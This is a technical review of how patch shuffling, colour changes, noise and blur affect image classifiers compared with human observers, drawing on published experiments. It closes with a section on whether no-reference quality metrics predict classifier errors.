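Shuffling an image's patches breaks up the object without hiding any of it. Burgert and colleagues cut 800 ImageNet images in 16 broad categories into grids of squares, shuffled the squares, and tested both networks and people. Twenty participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing.

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its original accuracy with a 3-by-3 grid but only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, where people kept 76%. Another ResNet-50 had classified most of the original images with high confidence, so the steep drop isn't due to the images being difficult to begin with.

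Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a part. The finer grid cuts more of these outlines but also adds more false edges, with ten lines across the image instead of four. The experiment can't separate the two effects. The weakness is not inherent to convolutional networks. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% on the finer grid, and ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. In the Patch Mixing experiments, training on mixed images also made ConvNeXt about as robust to shuffling as a Swin transformer.

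Local patterns alone are enough to classify many images. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) introduces BagNets, which score each small window of an image separately and average the scores, without using any information about how the windows fit together. BagNets reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with windows of 17 by 17 pixels, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with windows of 33 by 33. The paper also finds that BagNets and ordinary networks make decisions in many similar ways. *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) adds that ordinary convolutional networks implicitly learn class labels for single patches.

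The window size helps explain the shuffling results. On an image 224 pixels wide, about 43% of 33-pixel windows lie entirely inside one square of a 3-by-3 grid, but only about 2% do with a 6-by-6 grid. A network that relied on features of about this size would have few of them left intact on the 6-by-6 grid, where the basic ResNet-50 failed. This calculation fits the result but doesn't prove the cause, because ordinary networks also combine information over larger areas.

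### Why a few blocks can cost little in ratings but much in accuracy

BagNets also offer a simple model of how a small block can change a label. Suppose a network averages the evidence from $P$ windows, and $d_p$ is the amount by which window $p$ favours the true class over its closest rival. The network is right when

$$m=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}d_p>0$$

A block affects a larger share of an image's windows than of its pixels. On a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel square away from the borders covers 2% of the pixels but overlaps 11% of the 33-pixel windows. The effect on the label depends on how much evidence those windows contained before the distortion and what features the network detects in them afterwards.

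In an invented case with 100 windows, ten fall on the object and favour the true class by 5 each. The background is neutral, so $m$ is 0.50. Blocks then replace six windows with either neutral content or content that favours the rival by 4.

| Value of $m$ | Blocks on the background | Blocks on the object |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral blocks | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Blocks that favour the rival | 0.26 | −0.04 |

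The blocks cover the same area in all four cases, but the label changes only when they both hide the object and add misleading evidence. If neutral blocks covered more of the object, they would leave no evidence.

Real networks don't simply add up windows, but experiments support parts of this account. Classifiers can recognise objects from small pieces, hiding pieces causes errors, and distorting the main object does more harm than distorting the background. An edge detector will respond to the borders of plain coloured squares, but it is still conjecture whether those responses favour a wrong class or only weaken the right one.

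Observers in the TID databases also responded to how much area the squares covered, but they were comparing the whole image with its original. Two squares over a bird's head and beak cover about 1% of a TID2013 image, so the image could keep a fairly good rating while losing the parts that identify the species. Sixteen faint squares spread over the sky and branches would probably get a worse rating without changing the classifier's label.

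## When does a change of colour change the predicted class?

A colour change usually leaves an object's outline and surface pattern visible, so it does most harm when a network needs colour to tell classes apart. On ImageNet, wrong hues and colour casts lower the accuracy of convolutional classifiers by roughly 10 to 13 points. An ordinary change in saturation probably lowers it less, despite the poor results for saturation in TID2013.

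### The colour operations

Let $p$ be the value of a pixel's red, green or blue channel, and let $Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$ be its brightness.

| Operation | Effect on a pixel |
|---|---|
| Uniform brightness shift | Adds the same number $b$ to all three channels |
| Saturation scaling | Replaces each $p$ with $Y + k(p - Y)$ |
| Removal of colour | Sets $k = 0$, so every channel equals $Y$ |
| Hue rotation | Moves the hue by a fixed angle around the colour circle |
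| White-balance error | Multiplies the channels by the wrong factors before the camera's later processing |
| Colour quantisation | Rounds each channel to a few levels, $\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}(p/\Delta)$ |

Changes of colour can have very different effects on an image of a red strawberry, with RGB values (200, 40, 40), on a green leaf, with values (40, 120, 40). Adding 20 to every channel leaves the differences between the channels unchanged. Removing the colour gives the strawberry a grey level of 88 and the leaf 87, so the outline between them almost vanishes. A saturation factor of −1 produces a cyan strawberry on a purple leaf.

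People readily accept mild saturation changes, and rated the oversaturated image 4.21 out of 5. They seem to mind strong colour casts more. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, note that users often discard photographs with strong casts, which also keeps these images out of training sets collected from the web. For grey and recoloured photographs, most of the human evidence concerns recognition rather than perceived quality, and people can easily name an object in a picture that looks wrong to them.

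### How colour reaches the class scores

Before the first layer, the software usually subtracts a fixed mean $\mu_c$ from each colour channel $c$ and divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma_c$. Both numbers come from the training set, so this step can't remove a colour cast from an individual photograph. A first-layer filter with weights $w_{c,i}$ then computes, apart from a constant,

$$r=\sum_c\sum_i w_{c,i}\,\frac{p_{c,i}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

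where $i$ runs over the pixels in the filter's window. If every pixel gets brighter by $b$, the response changes by

$$b\sum_c\frac{1}{\sigma_c}\sum_i w_{c,i}$$

An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. They largely cancel, so the response hardly changes as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Saturation scaling has a different effect:

$$r(k)=r_{\text{grey}}+k\,(r-r_{\text{grey}})$$

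Here $r_{\text{grey}}$ is the filter's response to the grey version of the image. The part of the response that depends on colour shrinks or grows with $k$, and it changes sign when $k$ is negative. A filter that compares red with green would then respond to the strawberry as if it were the leaf. This can explain why, at equal pixel error, a saturation change may reduce accuracy more than a uniform brightness shift.

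*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) found that colour is represented mostly in shallow layers, while neurons in deeper layers tend to respond regardless of colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hue of an image and found that many channels in a ResNet-34 changed their response as early as the first layer.

Colour alone is rarely enough to identify an object. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two of shape, texture and colour at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and near zero with only colour. Whether shape matters more than texture is disputed. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) found five convolutional networks more sensitive to losing texture, after adjusting for how much each suppression operation reduces the differences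 between classes. The adjusted comparison did not include colour.

### Photographs without colour

Early networks lost a lot of accuracy on grey images. In the 2017 neuron study, the top-1 accuracy of VGG-M, an early convolutional network, fell from 72.5% to 48.9% on a subset of ImageNet. In Kihara and colleagues' 2026 test on the full validation set, a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%.

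The losses are smaller when the classes are broad. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) used 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and bottle. Without colour, the accuracy of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 fell by 4.8% on average. The accuracy of three human observers fell by 1.9%, which was not statistically significant, but three people are too few to rule out a small effect.

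Burgert and colleagues' comparison of people with newer networks also included grey images and again used broad categories. The figures below are the share of original accuracy that remained on the grey images.

| | Accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 99.9 |
| EfficientNet | 98.7 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 98.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.8 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 92.4 |
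| MobileNetV3 | 85.9 |

These figures probably understate the loss on ordinary photographs, because most of the test images were easy for a ResNet-50 to begin with. The broad categories also hide some errors, since a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another is still marked correct.

Much of the loss comes from too little training on grey images. Kihara and colleagues trained another ResNet-34 partly to match the outputs of a network that had learned from grey photographs. This ResNet-34 reached 69.5% on grey images and 74.6% on coloured ones. Better training could therefore recover at least 7 of the 11.5 points that the ordinary network loses, without reducing accuracy on coloured images.

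### Which classes depend on colour

Colour matters far more for classifying birds and flowers than for classifying broad categories. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained ResNet-18 on normally coloured images and tested it on three versions of each test set. The third version swaps the colour channels so that red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green, which rotates the hue by 120 degrees.

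| Test set (number of classes) | Pretrained on ImageNet | Normal (%) | Grey (%) | Swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | No | 61.4 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Birds (200) | Yes | 77.4 | 31.0 | 17.6 |
| Flowers (102) | No | 92.0 | 16.9 | 9.7 |
| Flowers (102) | Yes | 97.4 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Pets (37) | No | 68.6 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Pets (37) | Yes | 88.5 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| STL-10 (10) | No | 70.3 | 64.1 | 52.5 |
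| STL-10 (10) | Yes | 88.1 | 80.6 | 73.5 |

Wrong colours did more harm than missing colours in every row. A blue poppy gives the classifier evidence for some other flower, whereas a grey one only lacks colour evidence. The pattern across test sets was similar for DenseNet, MobileNet and BagNet, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the task matters more than the architecture.

Pretraining raised accuracy on grey flowers from 17% to 65%, so the grey images must contain much more useful evidence than the network had learned to use without pretraining. The bird set has only about 30 training images per class, and with so few examples, colour may be the easiest difference to learn.

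Singh and colleagues raise two possibilities, that the number of classes matters or that their subject does, and it isn't clear which matters more. They cite a human study by Tanaka and Presnell in which colour helped people recognise natural objects such as fruit but made little difference for objects such as aeroplanes. Burgert and colleagues' class-by-class analysis of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet doesn't show such a clear division. The classes that stood out for their reliance on colour included sunglass, tank suit, ladle and coffeepot. Several of these closely resemble others among the 1,000 classes (ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses"), so a small loss of evidence could change the label. For 94% of classes, scrambling local shape did more harm than removing colour.

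Colour can matter more in images other than everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues found that removing it substantially lowered accuracy on most of their medical image sets. Accuracy also fell notably on satellite and aerial images.

### Wrong hues and colour casts

On ImageNet, too, rotating the hue lowers accuracy slightly more than removing colour. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 averaged 61.8% accuracy over ten hue angles, or about 60.5% without the unrotated images, compared with 62.4% on grey images. A longer, more modern training recipe raised the average for rotated images to 64.0%, but it also raised accuracy on normal images to 75.9%. The loss from rotation therefore shrank only from about 13 points to 12.

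Kihara and colleagues also trained a ResNet-34 on stylised images, whose textures come from paintings. When shape and texture conflicted, it chose shape about twice as often as the ordinary network did, but its accuracy under hue rotation was almost the same. A network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes did worse, averaging 50.6% accuracy across the hue angles.

Colour changes as extreme as purple grass are rare in real photographs, but cameras do misjudge the colour of the light. Afifi and Brown emulated these white-balance errors using 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each also rendered at five colour temperatures in two camera styles. They fitted a colour conversion from the correct photograph to each of these versions. For a new image, their method blends the conversions from the 25 photographs with the most similar colours. The conversions include squares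 and products of the colour channels, because the camera's later processing makes the error too complicated to reproduce by scaling each channel separately.

The method lowered the accuracy of six convolutional networks on ImageNet's validation images by 10.2 to 11.2 points. AlexNet lost 11.2 points and the much deeper ResNet-101 lost 10.9. *Impact of Colour Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise found little benefit from deeper ResNets when it added colours to the image channels, though newer training methods helped. The strongest casts probably do more harm than Afifi and Brown's average suggests, because the average includes some nearly correct renderings, as one of the five temperatures is usually close to the right one.

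Their second test used raw camera files instead of emulated errors. They rendered 518 photographs of ten object types with various white-balance settings. AlexNet scored 79.2% with good automatic white balance and 73.4% across the varied settings, a loss of about 6 points. Correcting the colours before classification raised the lower score to 77.2%. The loss is better evidence of how real cameras affect accuracy than the ImageNet figure, but it comes from an easier task with far fewer scenes.

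### What colour augmentation covers

Colour augmentation changes the colours of training images at random. It helps most when the changes resemble those in the test. Afifi and Brown compared three versions on their camera files:

| AlexNet's training images | Automatic white balance (%) | Varied white balance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| With random hue, saturation and brightness | 79.0 | 77.1 |
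| With random shifts of red, green and blue | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| With emulated white-balance errors | 79.9 | 78.8 |

Training on images with the usual colour changes recovered about two thirds to three quarters of the accuracy lost to white-balance errors, even though those images look different from ones with real colour casts. Afifi and Brown argue that these changes model white-balance errors poorly.

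Singh and colleagues found a clearer gap between accuracy on colour-swapped and grey images. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on bird images with random colour changes and channel swaps, then trained it further on normal images. Accuracy on swapped images rose from 17.6% to 69.9%, close to the 71.5% on normal images. Accuracy on grey images reached only 45.4%, so the network evidently still relied on colour.

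The training also lowered accuracy by 6 points on normally coloured birds, but by less than 2 on flowers and pets. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes similar trade-offs in earlier work on negative and colour-shifted images.

Standard augmentation can also omit an operation. Kihara and colleagues trained their ResNet-34 with RandAugment, a common set of random edits that includes saturation, contrast and brightness but not hue, which may be one reason hue rotation still did so much harm. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a related limit in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. Their ResNet-50 networks, fine-tuned on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns, generalised to new shapes and rotations of the pattern but not to new colour schemes.

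### Are networks especially sensitive to saturation?

Feng and Cai's plots suggest that a change of colour can change the predicted class, because saturation changes produced some of the lowest similarities in TID2013. But that result comes from 125 images of 25 scenes. Zimmerli and colleagues tested random colour changes on all of ImageNet's validation images and counted how many correct predictions became wrong. They report each type of colour change separately for four CLIP models and two BEiTv2 models, all of which are transformers.

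| Random change | CLIP, correct predictions lost (%) | BEiTv2, correct predictions lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation, multiplied by 0.1 to 1.9 | 2.2–4.1 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Contrast, multiplied by 0.1 to 1.9 | 3.1–6.1 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Brightness | 8.7–15.0 | 5.5–5.8 |
| Hue, any angle | 10.8–16.1 | 7.7–7.9 |

For all six models, hue was the most harmful of the four changes and saturation was the least, even though the saturation range runs from nearly grey to almost twice the original.

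Brightness changes did far more harm in Zimmerli and colleagues' study than in TID2013, where a uniform shift hardly affected ResNet-152. Differences in strength explain much of the gap. TID2013's largest shift is about 23 grey levels out of 255. Zimmerli and colleagues describe adding a number between 0.3 and 1.7, which would turn many images entirely white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They more likely added between −0.7 and 0.7, or multiplied by 0.3 to 1.7. In either case, the brightest settings turn large areas pure white and destroy the edges there.

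The greyscale tests give a rough upper limit on how much desaturation harms convolutional networks. Removing all colour lowered ResNet-34's accuracy by about 11 points, so partial desaturation should lower it less. The tests don't limit the harm from oversaturation, but the transformer results and the high scores for both saturation changes in the Machine Preference Database make a large effect unlikely. Deliberately searching for colours that cause errors can do much more harm. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that changed hue and saturation together and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

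The inverted colours in some of TID2013's saturation images may explain most of the disagreement. If an image's colours typically differ from grey by 20 levels, removing all the colour lowers the PSNR only to about 22 decibels. Reaching the database's lowest level, 21 decibels, therefore takes extreme oversaturation or inversion. This means the most heavily distorted saturation images can resemble hue rotations, under which Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34 lost about 18% of its correct predictions. At that rate, the predicted class would change for four or five of the 25 scenes at a level with inverted colours, enough to produce a visible low tail in a density plot.

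## Why do noise and blur affect networks and people differently?

Noise adds false detail to an image, and blur removes real detail. People often recognise objects in distorted images that an ordinary ImageNet network misclassifies, partly because the network depends on a wider range of detail than people do. Noise and blur also change the typical strength of the network's internal responses, which its later layers have not learned to handle.

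### Types of noise and blur

| Distortion type | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| Additive Gaussian noise | Adds a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every colour value |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random number between −w and w, with every value equally likely |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise | Turns a random share of the pixels black or white and leaves the rest alone |
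| Spatially correlated noise | Adds random numbers that are similar at neighbouring pixels, so the grain looks coarser |
| Masked noise | Adds noise mainly where the image already has a lot of local contrast |
| Gaussian blur | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, in which the nearest pixels count most |
| Motion blur | Averages pixels along a line, as when a camera moves during the exposure |

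Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance, so finer patterns have higher frequencies. Fur has mostly high frequencies, and a gradual change of brightness across the sky has low ones. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and in photographs the low-frequency waves are much stronger than the high-frequency ones.

Gaussian noise has equal energy at every frequency, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explain in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019). It therefore hardly changes an image's strong coarse waves but can swamp its weak fine ones. Uniform and impulse noise behave similarly because they also affect each pixel independently. Correlated noise has more of its energy in the coarse waves.

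Gaussian blur weakens a wave with $f$ cycles per pixel by the factor

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 pixels leaves less than 1% of the strength of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels, but 73% of the strength of one that repeats every 16 pixels. Motion blur removes fine detail only along the direction of movement, so stripes parallel to the movement survive.

### From the first layer to the last

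Dodge and Karam looked at how VGG-16's filters responded to the Persian cat image from their 2016 study. Noise caused many responses in the first convolutional layer. Blur changed that layer's responses only slightly but greatly changed those in the last convolutional layer. The last layer's responses to the noisy image no longer looked noisy, but they also differed greatly from its responses to the original.

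A short calculation shows why noise has such a visible effect early on. Take a first-layer edge filter with weights $w_i$ that gives a response of zero on a smooth sky. Independent noise makes its response fluctuate around zero with standard deviation

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

VGG-16 then sets negative responses to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the fluctuations no longer cancel out. With Gaussian noise, the average response rises from 0 to $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$, so the next layer receives input from the empty sky similar to what it would receive from a faint texture.

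Blur weakens the response to fine edges without creating false responses, and it leaves the response to broad areas of brightness and colour almost unchanged. Dodge and Karam suggest that these small early changes grow as they pass through the network. This is plausible because later layers respond to combinations of many edges, but it is based on the filter responses to only one image.

Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, measured which of AlexNet's filters are most affected by blur and noise. Averaged over six strengths of each distortion, blur cut the network's accuracy from 57% to 23%, and noise cut it to 24%. They then replaced the output of one filter at a time with its output for the undistorted image and recorded how much accuracy improved. In the first layer, the filters most affected by blur mainly detected edges and stripes, and most were insensitive to colour. Noise most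 affected a mixture of these and filters that respond to blobs of particular colours.

Restoring the worst-affected half of the filters in any one layer recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the first layer's changes under blur matter for classification even though they are hard to see in the response maps.

### Shifted activation statistics

Some of the damage from blur is the same for every image. *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) plotted the high-level features of a few object classes before and after blurring the object. The features of the blurred images had all shifted together, away from those of the sharp ones. A shift that all images share carries no information about their class, so in principle the network could subtract it.

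Many convolutional networks contain a step that should do this. Batch normalisation rescales each response $z$ in a channel, the set of responses from one filter:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma_z}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_z$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and they stay fixed during testing. Suppose $\mu$ is 2, $\sigma_z$ is 1, and noise raises the channel's actual mean to 4. The rescaled responses then average 2 instead of 0, and the next layer receives values that were rare in training.

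In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated these statistics from the distorted test images, without using labels or changing the network's weights. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7% when they used all 50,000 images with the same distortion type and strength. It rose to 48.6% when they used only eight images at a time and combined their statistics with those from training. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also reached 48.7%, and found that about 32 images were enough for a large gain.

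Recalculating the statistics adds no information about the object, so mismatched statistics must have caused at least 11.5 points of the accuracy loss. ResNet-50 scores about 76% on clean images, so this is just under a third of the total loss. These figures are averages over all 15 distortion types, and the share may differ for noise and blur.

Schneider and colleagues also found that error rates rose with the size of the shift, and that the relation was especially close within a single family of distortions, such as noise or blur. The shift was largest in early and late layers that reduce the resolution of the response maps. That would fit noise acting early and blur acting late, but the layer-by-layer results combine all the distortions, so they can't confirm this explanation.

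Mismatched statistics matter less in some networks. Recalculating them didn't help a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and it made the largest version slightly worse. Versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation did only a little better than the ordinary version did before recalculation, so removing batch normalisation doesn't solve the problem.

### Which frequencies networks and people use

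Fine detail contains more evidence about an object's class than people can see. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. When only the coarsest patterns remained, the images looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%. Accuracy reached 50% on images with only very fine detail, which was nearly invisible to people. Ordinary training does not stop a network from relying on such detail, which noise and blur easily destroy.

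Yin and colleagues then added one wave at a time to ordinary images. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves with a typical size of only about 27 grey levels out of 255 cut ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects.

They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on noisy images and two trained on filtered images. One of these two used a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail, and the other used a high-pass filter, which removes coarse detail.

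| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

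The network that never received fine detail did better than the ordinary one under every type of noise and blur in the table, but much worse in fog, which mostly changes the coarse waves. Noise training had a similar but uneven effect, raising accuracy by about 25 points on noise but only 3 on defocus blur, so learning to ignore false detail doesn't fully prepare a network for missing detail.

Frequency can't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine waves more easily than coarse ones, because most of a photograph's content is in the coarse ones.

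In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured the range of frequencies that people and networks depend on. They took grey, low-contrast ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories and added noise within a band one octave wide (a doubling of frequency). For each of seven bands, they found the noise strength that cut accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough to do this, the band must be important for recognition.

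Noise disrupted recognition across a range of spatial frequencies 1.0 octave wide in the 14 people and 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide in the 76 networks. Noise just outside the human range therefore did not reduce people's accuracy but still caused errors in the networks. This is the most direct explanation of why noise affects the two differently, although each combination of frequency band and noise strength was tested with only about 31 images, and grey, low-contrast photographs are unusual inputs for most of the networks.

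The result is harder to apply to blur. People depended most on waves with roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, and on a 224-pixel image, a Gaussian blur of 4 pixels removes more than 99% of their strength. If people could use only these waves, they would fail at that level of blur. But Subramanian and colleagues note that removing a band of frequencies affects people differently from covering it with noise. People may be able to switch to coarser patterns when the finer ones are missing.

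### Noise hidden in texture

The location of noise also affects how visible it is. People see a pattern less easily against a background of similar frequency and orientation, an effect called visual masking. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can disappear in gravel. At the same pixel error, masked noise should therefore look better than noise spread evenly over the image.

Masked noise barely changed ResNet-152's predictions in TID2013, possibly because noise changes a filter's average response much less in textured areas than in smooth ones. Suppose noise adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of 1 to a filter's responses, and negative responses are then set to zero. On a smooth sky, the average response rises from 0 to 0.40. On gravel, where the responses already vary with a standard deviation of 5, it rises only from 1.99 to 2.03 (if the responses follow a bell curve), because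 the noise raises some responses and lowers others, and most keep their sign. Masked noise also leaves the smooth areas free of false texture.

This explanation is still conjecture. It could fail for classes that differ mainly in texture, because noise hidden in a bird's feathers may cover the markings that identify the species. The results from Subramanian and colleagues also give reason not to assume that noise is harmless to a network just because people don't notice it.

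In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) placed a faint striped patch on a background of stripes or noise and measured how much the patch changed the features of 45 image encoders. As the background got stronger, the patch had to be stronger to have the same effect. This relationship roughly matched human vision in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two families of models trained on very large image collections, but most of the other models didn't match it well.

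The study measured features rather than class predictions. It also used noise to hide a pattern, which is the reverse of masked noise, where a pattern hides the noise. A direct test would add equally strong noise to either the textured or the smooth parts of ImageNet photographs and compare accuracy.

### Early comparisons with people

In their 2016 study, Dodge and Karam remarked that people could easily recognise images with enough noise to push the networks' accuracy below 20%. They tested this a year later with 15 observers (Dodge and Karam, 2017, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*). The observers had to tell apart ten breeds of dog under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to 200, or Gaussian blur of 2 to 10 pixels. They could see example photographs of each breed while they answered.

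On clean images, people averaged 92.9% accuracy, about the same as the networks. On distorted images, people did much better than VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, even after the networks had been fine-tuned on the same type of distortion. People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern.

The networks also made different mistakes from people. Dodge and Karam compared the wrong breeds that people and networks chose and found no significant correlation. Under heavy distortion, the networks without fine-tuning assigned most images to one or two breeds.

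The procedure may have favoured people somewhat. Each image appeared first at its heaviest distortion and came back in a milder form only if the answer was wrong. An attentive participant could rule out an earlier answer when the image returned, which a network could not do. This advantage can't explain the gap at the heaviest distortion, where every image was new.

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues found a similar gap using 16 broad categories and five observers, who saw each image for 200 milliseconds. The table shows accuracy with and without uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale.

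| | No noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

This uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 15 grey levels. The experiments added it to greyscale images with contrast reduced to 30%, so it is equivalent to about 49 grey levels on a full-contrast photograph. When the noise was six times as strong, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled nearly every image "bottle".

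*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve distortions and nearly 83,000 human responses. People again did clearly better than the networks under uniform noise and blur. But a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on one distortion consistently beat people on that distortion. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had stayed well below human accuracy, probably because they had only 250 training photographs.

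A network specialised for salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Even when a network was trained on every other distortion in the set, its accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11–14%, compared with over 70% for a specialised network and about 6% for guessing. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. When people were asked to name the distortion in *DistortBench* (2026), the majority answer of three annotators was right for only 6 of 16 images with white noise and 3 of 6 with impulse noise.

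More encouragingly, Yin and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on impulse noise by 26 points. The difference may be due to the strength of the noise. In the 2018 experiments, salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels, and the images with uniform noise also had low contrast and no colour.

### What newer models do

By 2021, the best models had overtaken people on most of these tests. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images, including noise and blur. Training set size had the largest effect. Convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images were more accurate than ordinary ImageNet networks, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded average human accuracy. The observers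 again had only 200 milliseconds per image, so people with more time might do better.

Errors still differed. To measure this, the study used error consistency:

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e}$$

where $o$ is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right on 80% of images, $e$ is 0.68, so even 68% agreement gives a $\kappa$ of zero. Two people agreed more closely than a person and a model did, while most models made errors similar to one another's.

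In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data after grouping the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. This avoids comparing blur that people find easy with noise that they find hard. Under strong blur, people often outperformed the models. Convolutional networks' errors resembled people's fairly well under uniform noise of moderate difficulty, but their error consistency with people fell close to zero under strong blur or strong uniform noise.

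Models trained on images and text together, such as CLIP and BLIP, matched human errors most consistently, and did especially well under strong blur. No model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. These results come from only four participants for each distortion at each strength, and from models that are several years old.

The newest comparison of accuracy, by Li, Klein and colleagues in 2025, uses distortions other than ordinary noise and blur. The best models matched or slightly surpassed people on the mosaics in *LAION-C*, and far outperformed the best human observer when patches or geometric shapes covered parts of the image. Older networks such as ResNet remained well behind people on the more complex distortions. The best recent models would probably also do well under ordinary noise and blur, which are much more common in their training data. However, neither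 Li, Klein and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested the large multimodal models of late 2026 on ordinary noise and blur.

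## Can an image quality score tell when a classifier will fail?

Someone running a classifier on camera images usually has neither true labels nor undistorted originals. A no-reference quality metric requires neither, so it could in principle flag images the network is likely to get wrong. It can't do this perfectly, because some distortion types reduce accuracy more than others at the same quality. In practice, current metrics are poor at identifying which individual images a network will mislabel, though they are better at ranking strengths of a single distortion. Scores computed from class probabilities predict errors best, but they measure a classifier's confidence more than an image's appearance.

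### Quality metrics on ImageNet-C

Drenkow and Unberath wanted a score that estimates how hard an image collection is for classifiers, without training a network on that collection. They tested four no-reference metrics on ImageNet-C, with ResNet-34, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B as the classifiers. BRISQUE uses hand-designed statistics of brightness patterns. ARNIQA and CLIP-IQA are newer metrics built on trained networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

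ImageNet-C contains 75 distorted copies of the 50,000-image validation set, one for each combination of 15 distortion types and five strengths. Drenkow and Unberath calculated the average quality score and average accuracy for each copy, then measured the correlation between them across the 75 copies. They also tried to predict individual errors with a logistic regression, which turns an image's quality score into the probability of a correct classification. They fitted it on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the rest.

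The second test's result is an AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen image that the network labelled correctly above a randomly chosen one that it mislabelled. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ranges in the table cover the three networks.

| Metric | Rank correlation, 75 groups | AUC, single images |
|---|---|---|
| ARNIQA | 0.01–0.13 | 0.50–0.52 |
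| Total variation | 0.05–0.15 | 0.48–0.50 |
| BRISQUE | 0.25–0.43 | 0.55–0.57 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.38–0.43 | 0.57–0.60 |

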